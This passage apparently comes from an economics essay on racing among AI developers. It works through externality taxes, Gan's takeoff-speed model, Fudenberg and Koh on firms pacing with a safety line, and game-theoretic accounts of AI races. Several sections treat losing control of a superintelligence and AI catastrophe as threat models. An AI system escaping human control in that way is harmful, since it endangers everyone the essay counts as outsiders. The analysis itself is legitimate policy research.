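The example so far assumes that a disaster would harm only the developers. Suppose outsiders would also lose 500. Each fast developer then adds 50 to outsiders' expected losses. The developers' own payoffs don't change, so they race as before, but the total loss when the first one speeds up rises from 10 to 60. The correct tax rises from 32 to 82.

Most of that tax now covers the disaster risk. A charge for this risk alone would be 60, well above the 22 that a developer gains from speed, so it would be enough to stop the race. This is true whenever a disaster would cost outsiders more than 120, which is only a little more than the prize. If AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale that many researchers fear, a tax on the full risk would be more than enough to stop the race. The lost odds matter for taxation mainly when the charge covers only a small part of the risk,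 for example because regulators underestimate it or companies cannot pay.

Outsiders' losses also make an agreement between developers a less reliable protection for the public. The developers in the example would agree to be careful because racing lowers their combined expected payoff by 20. But suppose the prize grows to 130 when both are fast, because revenue arrives sooner. Each then expects 0.8 × 65 = 52, more than the 50 it would get if both were careful. They would now agree to go fast, with an expected loss to outsiders of 100. The common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has the same limitation, because it is the best rule for the developers and the calculation leaves out both consumers' gains and outsiders' losses.

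### The two harms in the 2013 model

In the 2013 model, the balance between the two harms depends on enmity, e, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. When e = 1, a losing team gets nothing whether the winner's AI works or fails. A rival's carelessness can then hurt a team only by reducing its chance of winning, so all the harm between teams is positional. A disaster harms only the team that causes it, just as only the buyer pays for an interview suit.

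Below e = 1, a losing team still gets 1 − e if the winner's AI works, so a disaster costs it something and both kinds of harm appear. Their sizes follow from the case where teams don't know anyone's capability. Suppose one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε below the equilibrium level s = µ/(en). Its rivals together lose ε/µ in winning chances, each unit of which is worth s·e, so the positional harm is

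(ε/µ) × s·e = ε/n

The team wins one race in n. When it does, each of the other n − 1 teams faces an additional risk ε of losing 1 − e, so the harm from hazard is

(n − 1)(1 − e)ε/n

The second harm is therefore (n − 1)(1 − e) times the first. With two teams and e = 0.5, the hazard harms rivals half as much as their lost odds of winning do. With five teams at the same enmity, it harms them twice as much. A race among many moderate rivals thus resembles pollution more than a race between two bitter rivals does, even before counting harm to anyone outside the race.

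### Frank's tax on positional harm

Economists have long accepted taxes on pollution. Frank (2008), in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, argues for treating positional harm the same way. He starts from John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. Frank holds that positional harm can meet this test because it does more than hurt people's feelings. In the United States, for instance, good schools tend to be in expensive neighbourhoods, so when other families spend more on housing, a family has to spend more too or send its children to a worse school.

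As evidence, the 2004 lecture reports a study of 181 American school districts by Frank and two colleagues. They measured inequality by dividing the income of a family at the 95th percentile by the median family's income. Where this ratio was higher by one, the median house price was about $38,000 higher, compared with a sample average of just under $125,000, after adjusting for median income and some other differences. This fits the idea that spending at the top pushes up spending below, though unequal districts may differ in other ways that make houses expensive.

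Frank thinks harm alone does not justify intervention, because stopping it harms someone too. He takes this point from Coase, who used the example of a noisy factory next to a doctor's office. If the two cannot negotiate, the state should put the burden on whichever can solve the problem more cheaply, which may mean the doctor has to move.

Where intervention is justified, Frank prefers taxes to detailed rules. The model is the effluent charge, a fee on each unit of pollution, which leads the firms that can clean up most cheaply to cut the most. Tradable permits also put a price on emissions, and after a 1990 law introduced them, American power plants cut sulphur dioxide ahead of schedule and for less than expected. For positional spending, Frank proposes a tax on total consumption that rises steeply with the amount spent. The proposed rates start at 20% and reach 70% on spending above $500,000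 a year (McClure and Lee, 2024, *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*).

Buyers could lose very little of what they value under such a tax. Frank gives the example of a man who earns $1,500 a month and follows the jewellery trade's rule of spending two months' salary on an engagement ring. With a 200% tax on diamonds, he could buy a $1,000 stone and pay $2,000 in tax. The ring would show the same commitment as before because everyone else's stone would be smaller too, and the government would have $2,000 to spend on roads.

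Frank's example of dangerous jobs is closer to AI. Some parents accept riskier work for higher pay to afford a house near a good school. If many do this, house prices rise, half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half, and the parents are less safe. Each worker and employer may be happy with their contract, but it harms other parents, who must take similar risks or fall behind. Likewise, a developer and its customers might be happy with an early release that pressures other developers to cut their testing.

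### The objections and the replies

Kashdan and Klein objected that Frank's tax would slow innovation. In McClure and Lee's summary, rich people who buy new products pay for the experiments that later make those products cheap. McClure and Lee add the example of Ford's Model T, which cost $850 in 1909 and about $260 in 1924, by which time nearly half of American households had one. They think a luxury tax in 1909 might have prevented this.

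In *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously*, Frank answers that the tax would move money from consumption to investment, leaving more for research, and that makers of capital goods innovate too. McClure and Lee reply that investment cannot move so freely, because machines and skills built for one purpose often don't suit another, and producers learn what to improve from their customers.

This reply of Frank's doesn't help much with AI, where a tax on racing would fall on research itself, but another does. Frank never claimed that all arms races are bad, and accepts that some are good because the winner's reward is much smaller than the benefit to everyone else. The transistor, for example, was worth far more to the world than to its inventors. Frank considers it an empirical question whether a particular race is helpful or wasteful.

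To include such benefits in the two-developer example, suppose each developer that speeds up gives users benefits worth 15 because they get better models sooner. If a disaster would harm only the developers, the correct tax falls from 32 to 17. Both developers would pay it and race, and they should, because users gain more than the 10 that the developers lose from each increase in speed. If a disaster would also do 500 worth of harm to outsiders, the correct tax is 67 and neither should race. The innovation objection is therefore a good reason to count the benefits of speed, but it does not show whether they outweigh the risk.

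Another objection is Pigou's point about the better machine, that harm to a competitor need not be harm to society. McClure and Lee make a related charge, that Frank ignores the value of what the supposed polluter produces. In the example, Pigou's point holds for the 27 that passes from one developer to the other. If speed carried no risk and no other cost, stopping the race would save nothing and a tax would be pointless. But his point doesn't apply to the risk that developers create to win the 27. The case for intervention has to rest on that risk, and the transfer explains why developers create it.

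The writer Michael Shermer raised a more political objection, that a government with the power to correct such harms will keep extending its reach until it threatens liberty. Frank shares this worry but replies that governments have regulated behaviour for thousands of years, and people on the whole are freer than they used to be. To limit overreach, he would count indirect harm only where evidence allows a plausible estimate of its size, for example by comparing wages in dangerous and safe jobs. This standard is hard to meet for harm from AI. Investors put a price on developers' prospects, but no market offers a similar comparison for the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

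Shermer supported a helmet rule in competitive cycling because a private association had made it, and riders who disliked it could start another association. Frank agrees that private rules are often better than laws, but says they would not have worked for acid rain. Power plants in the Midwest were killing trees and fish in the eastern states and Canada, and far too many people were affected to negotiate with the plants. The people an AI disaster would harm are also too numerous to negotiate with AI developers.

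## How much of the race comes from the contest

The two-developer example separated the contest effect from the hazard externality using invented numbers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, examines how much each contributes to racing in a model where three developers race toward AI that outperforms human experts. With Gan's settings, racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and a common rule that sets one speed limit for every developer would reduce it to 6%. The contest accounts for 91% or 39% of the difference, depending on how one counts.

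### Speed and danger

The race takes place during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own compute, which doubles every six months, and devotes a fixed share x of it to making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

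Quadrupling the compute spent on capability research doubles its pace. Research also becomes ten times as productive over the period, because better models help with it. A developer that spends half its compute this way finishes in 18 months. For any other share, Gan's formula for the number of months comes to

T(x) = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x))

Cutting the share from 50% to 25% lengthens the period by only about four months, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. At a share of 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months. A developer's compute grows about 2,900-fold in that time, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the developer had at the start.

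Every month of running a powerful model carries some risk, and so does every step to a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Each month of safety research adds knowledge that makes all later stages about 8% safer.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the danger added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

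The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers H. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also prolongs each dangerous stage. When developers spend half their compute on capability research, the extra knowledge from a month's delay lowers H by about 0.11 and the longer exposure raises it by about 0.03. The net reduction is 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's units, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. At slower speeds V is smaller, because there is less danger left to remove.

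The analysis below depends on safety research producing useful knowledge during a delay. If it produced none, delay would only prolong the exposure to risk, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Where each developer stops

A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them own. If there is no catastrophe, each developer keeps a business worth 1 and one of them also wins a prize worth 3. Developer i wins the prize with probability

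pᵢ = e^(−κTᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−κTⱼ)

where the T's are the developers' finishing dates and κ measures how much a head start matters. Only the differences between dates count, because finishing a month earlier together multiplies every term in the formula by the same factor. At κ = 0 the prize is a lottery, and when κ is very large the first to finish almost always wins. Gan sets κ at 0.075 a month, so a developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time.

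Suppose a common rule delays all three developers by a month. Their odds don't change, and H falls by the full V. But everything they hope to own arrives a month later, which reduces its present value by r = 0.25%, or about 3% a year. The best rule for the developers therefore adds delay until V falls to r.

Now suppose each developer chooses for itself and the prize is a lottery. A developer still loses 0.25% from a month's delay. But only one developer is slowing down, and it is responsible for a third of the danger, so H falls by V/3. The developer ignores that its delay also makes the other two safer, which is the hazard externality. It stops slowing down when V/3 = r, or V = 0.75%. With N developers, it stops at V = Nr.

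With the contest restored, delay also costs winning odds. If the three are level, falling a month behind lowers a developer's chance of the prize by about 1.67 percentage points. Since the prize is worth 3, that is an expected loss of 0.05. The developer's expected wealth is 2, made up of its own business and a one-in-three chance of the prize, so the loss is 2.5%. A month's delay now costs 2.75% in total and still lowers H by only V/3. The developer therefore accepts the delay only if V is at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. The general condition is

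V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize's share of everything at stake, here one half.

If N is 1, the condition becomes V = r. A developer with no rivals would therefore go at the speed of the common rule and accept the same 6% risk, because it would lose more from further delay than it would gain from the added safety.

The table gives the results for three developers, including a case in which they compete for the prize but each counts all the harm its own research does to the others.

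| | V at the stopping point | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% a month | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75% a month | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Both (racing) | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

Most of the rule's benefit comes from a delay of several years. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, it would lower the risk to 47% at best.

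### Why the order matters

Removing the contest from the race lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the 69-percentage-point gap between racing and the common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by only another 27 points, or 39% of the gap.

The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. The contest raises what a developer loses from a month's delay from 0.25% to 2.75%. The hazard externality then triples the benefit a month's delay must have before a developer will accept it, because each developer counts only a third of that benefit. Alone, the contest adds 27 percentage points to the common rule's 6% risk, and the hazard externality adds 6. Together they add 69, because another 36 points arise only when both forces are present. Removing either force eliminates those 36 points, so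 they are all attributed to whichever one Gan removes first.

This problem is common in economics. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) recommends averaging over every possible order. With two causes, this splits the joint effect equally, so the contest accounts for 27 + 18 = 45 of the 69 points, or 65%.

The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but it doesn't predict what any policy would do. The risks in the table are more useful for that. A policy that only ended the contest would leave a risk of 12%, while one that only made developers count the harm they do to each other would leave 33%.

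### If the technology is less dangerous

Gan repeats the calculation for a technology that carries a 25% risk at full speed. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, a gap of 21 percentage points. If Gan removes the contest first, it accounts for 69% of this gap, and if he removes it second, 20%. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality is the larger cause.

This happens because Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research and sets κ, the strength of the contest, to whatever value makes this an equilibrium. At that speed, a month's delay is worth 8.3% when the risk is 75%. Impatience and the hazard externality explain why developers would turn down a month worth up to 0.75%, and Gan attributes the other 7.5% to the contest. When the risk is 25%, a month is worth only 1.7%, so only about 1% is left to attribute to the contest.

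In this model, the contest is whatever the other two causes leave unexplained. Developers might also hurry because they want revenue sooner, fear a foreign rival, or think the danger is smaller than Gan assumes. In the model, any hurry from these motives would count as an effect of the contest.

If developers believe the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make them go at least as fast as Gan assumes, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%. Those figures are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher. Still, developers who believed the full-speed risk was that low would have reason to race even if speed did not improve their chances of winning.

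Direct evidence on the value of a head start would help settle this. The same racing speed implies that a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5 in the 75% case, but only by about 1.1 in the 25% case. Anthropic overtook OpenAI, which shows that a lead can be lost, but a single reversal is compatible with either figure.

### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. It gives the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies "for the sake of example" and says its writers are highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard it will be to make AI safe. The example also includes a 40% risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan adds the assumption that a 12-month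 pause at the start would achieve the same 40%, and uses it to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger.

The assumption about racing speed has more support. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates of the share of compute spending that developers devote to research and development. OpenAI's share was about three quarters in 2024 and about half in 2025, and Anthropic's was about 60% in 2025. Anthropic's own accounts imply that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, though that includes serving free users. These figures include some safety work and predate the takeoff period, but they make 50% a reasonable guess.

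The contest's share of the gap does not depend much on the guess about how much compute racing developers spend on capability research. If they spent 25% or 75%, removing the contest first would still close 90% or 92% of the gap. When Gan varies the other inputs one at a time and refits the model, the figure stays between 69% and 96%, with the lowest value at a 25% risk. If compute doubles every 20 months instead of every six, the figure is 89%. All these figures are for removing the contest first, which is the order that favours it. Averaged over both orders, the contest's share stays above one half in every check except the one with a 25% risk.

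The predicted risk is much more sensitive to κ. If Gan halves κ and keeps everything else the same, developers spend 8% of their compute on capability research and the risk falls from 75% to 49%. If Gan doubles κ, they spend all of it except the 5% reserved for safety, and the risk rises to 81%. The model is therefore better evidence for the claim that the contest matters than for any particular forecast of developers' speed.

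### What the model holds fixed

Unlike the firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Gan's developers cannot cut their safety work, because Gan fixes the safety share at 5%. Customers bring in no revenue in Gan's model, so a developer free to choose would move all its customers' compute into safety research. Racing is dangerous in this model only because it leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. If rivalry also leads developers to skip tests, the model does not include that harm.

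Gan calculates the effect of requiring every developer to do more safety work. If 25% of compute must go to safety, racing developers put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54%. They speed up because safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous, so they gain less from a month's delay. Under a common rule, the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will not slow the race.

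Each developer also has to keep the same research share throughout the takeoff period, so it cannot slow down for the dangerous last stages or respond when a rival pulls ahead. The AI Futures Project points out that limiting research to a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time early on, when models are still weak, although time is worth more later. A rule that became stricter as models improved might therefore achieve the same safety with less delay than Gan's 69 months.

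Counting outsiders' losses, which the model leaves out, could change the decomposition. Suppose outsiders stood to lose nine times as much as the developers together. A developer that had to count all the harm from its research would weigh ten times as much damage, so it would stop at V = 0.275% instead of 2.75%. That is almost the speed of the developers' common rule, even with the contest in place. Removing the hazard externality first would therefore close nearly the whole gap, and almost none of it would be attributed to the contest. Removing the contest first would still lower the risk to 12%. So when a disaster would mostly harm outsiders, either remedy alone could close most of the gap, provided it was complete.

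### Publishing every discovery

In Gan's model, developers would slow to the speed of the common rule, even without a limit, if they all published their capability findings immediately. They would all be working from the same knowledge, so extra research by one developer would bring everyone's finishing date forward by the same amount. No developer could get ahead, and the contest would disappear.

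Publication would also remove the hazard externality. If one of three developers does enough extra research to finish a month earlier by itself, sharing the results moves all three developers' finish dates forward by a third of a month. The developer gains r/3 and faces V/3 of added hazard. Because the gain and the hazard shrink by the same factor, the developer stops at V = r, as it would under a common rule. Publication lowers the average share of compute spent on capability research to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if only the contest ended.

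The AI Futures Project would use the same incentive on a smaller scale. It proposes that companies devote a minimum share of their compute to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that secretly used this compute for capability research would fund the work alone, while its competitors would also benefit from the published results. Auditors would therefore not need to judge whether each project was about safety. However, companies might keep their best algorithms out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

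Real publication is slower and less complete than the model requires. Any lag gives the publisher a head start, and with Gan's κ, a six-month head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.6. Research that is never published gives a lasting advantage. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. One reason they gave was that such models could speed up the company's own research. They also mentioned pressures in the other direction, including the need for revenue, leaks by employees and a culture of boasting.

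Current practice gives little reason to expect full disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how companies develop most leading models, especially those used only internally, and notes that some secrecy protects trade secrets. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95 out of 100 and xAI scored 14. The five companies it covered from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored in the middle. The index attributes this to large companies wanting to avoid a very low ranking but having little incentive to be highly transparent. Because the index covers many kinds of disclosure besides research findings, it is only indirect evidence about what companies would publish.

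Publication would also help foreign competitors, which Gan's model of the three developers leaves out. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind American ones but would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because much of their progress comes from American models and algorithms. It therefore considers full publication more attractive as part of an international agreement than as something the United States does alone.

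A foreign rival also weakens the case for a purely domestic common rule. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign competitor that starts six months behind and keeps racing. If the domestic developers slowed to the 0.06% share, it would overtake them after about 13.6 months. The smallest constant share that keeps them ahead is 0.85%, which leaves a worldwide risk of 72%, compared with 80% if everyone races. A share of 2.5% lowers the risk to 57%, because slower domestic development gives the foreign competitor more time to reach dangerous capabilities itself. The 6% risk under the common rule is therefore possible only if the rule also binds foreign competitors.

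## When rivals race and when they hold back

In the 2013 model and in Gan's, each developer chooses its course once and keeps to it. Real developers can watch one another and change speed at any time, so they might hold back together without anyone forcing them to. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would do this.

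### Two firms and a safety line

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability A is the sum of its past progress, so a year at full speed adds one unit. Safety also advances, at a fixed rate g that is below full speed and independent of the firms. The safety level can be thought of as the capability of the most advanced AI that current safety methods can control. There is no danger while both firms are at or below this level. When either is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

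Until then, the profit of firm i is

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

so its own progress raises its profit at the rate α and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate β. The β term is the positional externality. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Development costs nothing, so the only reason to slow down is to avoid a disaster.

Suppose the firms are level with each other and with the safety line. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year and there is no risk. At a discount rate of r, future profits are then worth

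P = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

times current annual profit. If both race forever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. With a constant hazard of λ a year, racing is worth

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

With r = 0.10, α − β = 0.04 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 1/0.08 = 12.5 years of current profit. At a hazard λ of 0.05, racing is worth 1/0.11 = 9.1 years. The two are equal at λ = 0.02, because racing adds two percentage points to annual profit growth and the hazard exactly cancels that gain. In general, both firms do better by pacing when λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

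### Stuck in a race that neither wants

What the firms actually do also depends on α and β separately. The table assumes α = 0.12 and β = 0.08.

| Hazard a year | Both race | Both pace | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.3 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 0.05 | 9.1 | 12.5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.07 | 7.7 | 12.5 | Pacing |

At an annual hazard of 0.01, both firms race and prefer this to joint restraint, so they face no dilemma between themselves. Over 30 years, however, this hazard adds up to a 26% chance of disaster. Outsiders might well object, but an agreement between the firms could not protect them because neither firm would want one.

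At a hazard of 0.05, both firms would rather pace, but they can get stuck in a race. Suppose one firm is slightly ahead of its rival and level with the safety line. If it slows to the speed of safety, it avoids the hazard until the rival catches up, but its profit growth falls by (1 − g)α, or six percentage points a year. If the rival slows too, the firm's profit growth falls by only two points, because the rival's progress erodes its profit more slowly. Avoiding a hazard of 0.05 is worth losing two points but not six, so the firm paces if its rival will and races otherwise.

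Above 0.06, a leader would slow down even if it expected its rival to keep racing, so racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that pauses can count on its rival's self-interest, because once the rival is alone in front, the rival's own speed determines the danger and it has good reason to wait.

The two cutoffs, 0.02 and 0.06, differ by (1 − g)β. Without the positional externality, a rival's progress would do no harm, β would be zero, and the cutoffs would coincide, so firms in this model could not get trapped in a race that both wanted to leave.

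Threats do not help below the lower cutoff. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever once either has raced. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this arrangement holds exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is the same condition as before.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier, because staying level with safety then means giving up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.008 and 0.024, and at a hazard of 0.05 only pacing remains. This is more hopeful than Gan's finding that developers use up part of any safety gain by racing faster.

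Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Two level firms already past the safety line would have to pause, and they would remain exposed to the hazard until safety caught up. At a hazard of 0.05, pausing is worthwhile only if they are less than about 2.9 units past the line, a distance that takes safety nearly six years to cover. Beyond that distance, they keep racing, so firms that wait too long to slow down can reach a point where pausing is no longer worthwhile.

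Pacing also requires more of a leader than of a follower. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh construct, a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader may have to wait for it. In one of their examples, a leader that waits for a rival that never slows ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced, but that loss is enough to keep the leader racing.

The model's weakest assumption is that both firms can see the safety line, because no measure of it exists for AI. Two developers who disagreed about where the line was would also disagree about whether the other was pacing or racing, and each might believe that the other had started racing first. The model also assumes that safety advances at a fixed speed, which is a simplification because developers do much of the safety research themselves and could speed it up.

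### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag of L years between building a model and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees only what a firm has deployed. A firm that secretly races then gains L years before its rival reacts, and it keeps the resulting lead of (1 − g)L afterwards. With a constant hazard, the value of cheating on a rival that paces comes to

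B(L) = (1 − e^(−cL))/c + R·e^(−cL), where c = r + λ − α + gβ

The first term is the profit earned while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the profit after the rival has found out and started to race. Pacing continues as long as B(L) is no more than P.

In the example, rivals can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.05 if the lag is no more than about 15 years. At 0.03 the limit is 3.4 years, and at 0.022 it is less than eight months. The lag therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Above the upper cutoff, rivals can sustain pacing with any lag. An AI race may move much faster than this example. If all its yearly rates were ten times as high, the three limits would be about a year and a half, four months and three weeks.

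Developers who want to pace themselves would therefore gain from showing each other their internal progress, for example by letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's strength could make a race more dangerous, but here it lets developers respond to cheating, which makes cheating less attractive.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

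Many people who write about AI doubt that developers or countries could ever hold back together. They see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if the other stopped, rather than a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post about superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), quotes two people who doubt that restraint would last, then disputes their view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control agreement would be very unstable because a few months' delay could leave a country behind permanently, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement and would expect the other to do the same. Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using and can keep to retaliate if attacked.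 Ash argued that building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so a country that has held back cannot retaliate once its rival succeeds. Ash concluded that deterrence would fail unless the chance of losing control of the AI was well above 50%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use a formal model to reach a milder conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. In the model, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated programme without seeing each other's choice, and one of them is certain to build AGI. If the advantage of being first is greater than the perceived risks of hurrying, both are likely to accelerate. If the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

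The post's reply to Ash depends on two quantities, the value W of winning with a safe AI and the loss D from a catastrophe. If p is the chance that the builder loses control, a country that builds alone expects (1 − p)W − pD. When both hold back, each gets 0. Building alone is therefore worse than holding back together when

p > W / (W + D)

Ash's 50% threshold is right if a catastrophe is only as bad as victory is good. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more.

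Suppose W is 10, D is 90 and losing to a rival's safe AI is worth −10. With a 5% risk, a lone builder expects 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% risk, a lone builder expects 8 − 18 = −10, and the game is a stag hunt. A developer who holds back while the other builds still does worst, with −26, compared with −18 if both build. Holding back is then the better choice if the other developer is more than 44% likely to do the same. A larger loss from defeat would raise this percentage, making trust harder to establish, but it could not turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, because the risk threshold between the two games doesn't depend on that loss.

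One reader of the post objected that victory might be worth far more than this to the people in charge, since a superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. That would raise W, and therefore the threshold. The objection is serious because the two sides' private estimates of W and D determine which game they are in, and outsiders can only guess at those estimates.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, losing control of the system would be disastrous, and the few people who controlled it could overpower their own government. A country that cared above all about survival should then prefer that nobody build it. In their example, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if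 it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. It therefore builds, but it would stop if inspections lowered the chance of China building to less than 10%.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections need not be perfect. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1, while a side that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice whenever the chance that the other side complies is above one in nine. These payoffs favour restraint because Katzke and Futerman assume that states want safety more than victory. A company that hopes for a large market may find winning much more attractive.

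Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy, and finds that the size of a catastrophe then cancels out of the players' calculation. This shows that racing makes sense against a rival that races, which is true in both games. It doesn't show that racing is unavoidable, though it looks like the strongest formal argument for that claim.

Secrecy gives the pessimists a better argument. Even firms that want to hold back together cannot if each could build a long lead before the other noticed. Fast breakout, as Aschenbrenner describes it, has the same effect as a long lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because both increase what a firm can gain by cheating before anyone responds.

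The two games can also arise from the same model. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can deploy an AI product now or test it for another period. For some values of the first-mover advantage and the risk, deploying early is the only equilibrium. For others, waiting is also an equilibrium, and the firms rush only because each is afraid of missing out. Rushing is more likely when the products are technically similar. A firm gains from being first only if both products turn out to be safe, because otherwise it has either nothing to sell or no competitor to keep out, and similar products are more likely to both be safe.

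Choi and colleagues also find that rivals can hold back too much. If testing reveals little and the products are alike, each firm may wait for the other to try its product on the public, so fewer deploy than would be best for the two firms jointly. This result depends on firms being able to withdraw a product that proves unsafe, so it applies to ordinary failures and not to an irreversible disaster.

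The developers' own statements do not settle the dispute, because players in either game would support a pause that bound everyone, as Hassabis said he would. Developers would reveal more by saying whether they would slow down if their competitors had already stopped and could not restart.

Developers who estimate the risk differently may face different games. In the example above, a developer who thinks the risk is 5% faces a prisoner's dilemma, while a rival who thinks it is 20% faces a stag hunt. The first races whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, races too. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) includes a related warning to governments that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. A country that races because it wrongly assumes it is in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore cause the race it expected.

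### Does another rival add to the danger?

The least cautious competitor also decides the outcome in Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful, but beyond some unknown level they cause a catastrophe that strikes everyone. If x is a player's looseness, its chance of winning is

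xᵢᵏ / (x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ + … + x_Nᵏ)

where k measures how decisive a technical advantage is. Winning is worth v, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs 1. Only the loosest player affects the risk. Anyone stricter gives up winning odds without making the world safer, so all players end up equally loose, at a level that depends on whichever of them wants the prize most.

There are many such levels. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a player whose rivals are all reckless gains nothing from being careful. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium, which players could reach if they moved one after another or recognised that it was best for all of them. A developer with no rivals would have no reason to loosen its restrictions. Two developers are enough to create the danger, but if v is at most 1, adding more makes the safest equilibrium safer.

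A small increase in looseness raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 9/100 for ten, so the increase helps less in a crowded field. The harm to the player does not shrink in the same way, because a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others it kills. A polluter, by contrast, bears a smaller share of the damage when more people share it.

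Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their model of firms that share a fixed pool of resources. In this model, adding firms makes the race riskier, and in a crowded market firms race to build even an AGI that they expect to harm them.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Five equal firms compete to build an AI that is worth 100 to its owner if it is safe. There is a 60% chance that it will cause a disaster, in which case every firm would lose 100. The winner therefore expects 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20. A firm that drops out while the others carry on faces the same risk of disaster, so it expects −60. If it stays in, it has a one-in-five chance of winning and expects −60 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = −52. All five stay in, although each would prefer that nobody build the AI.

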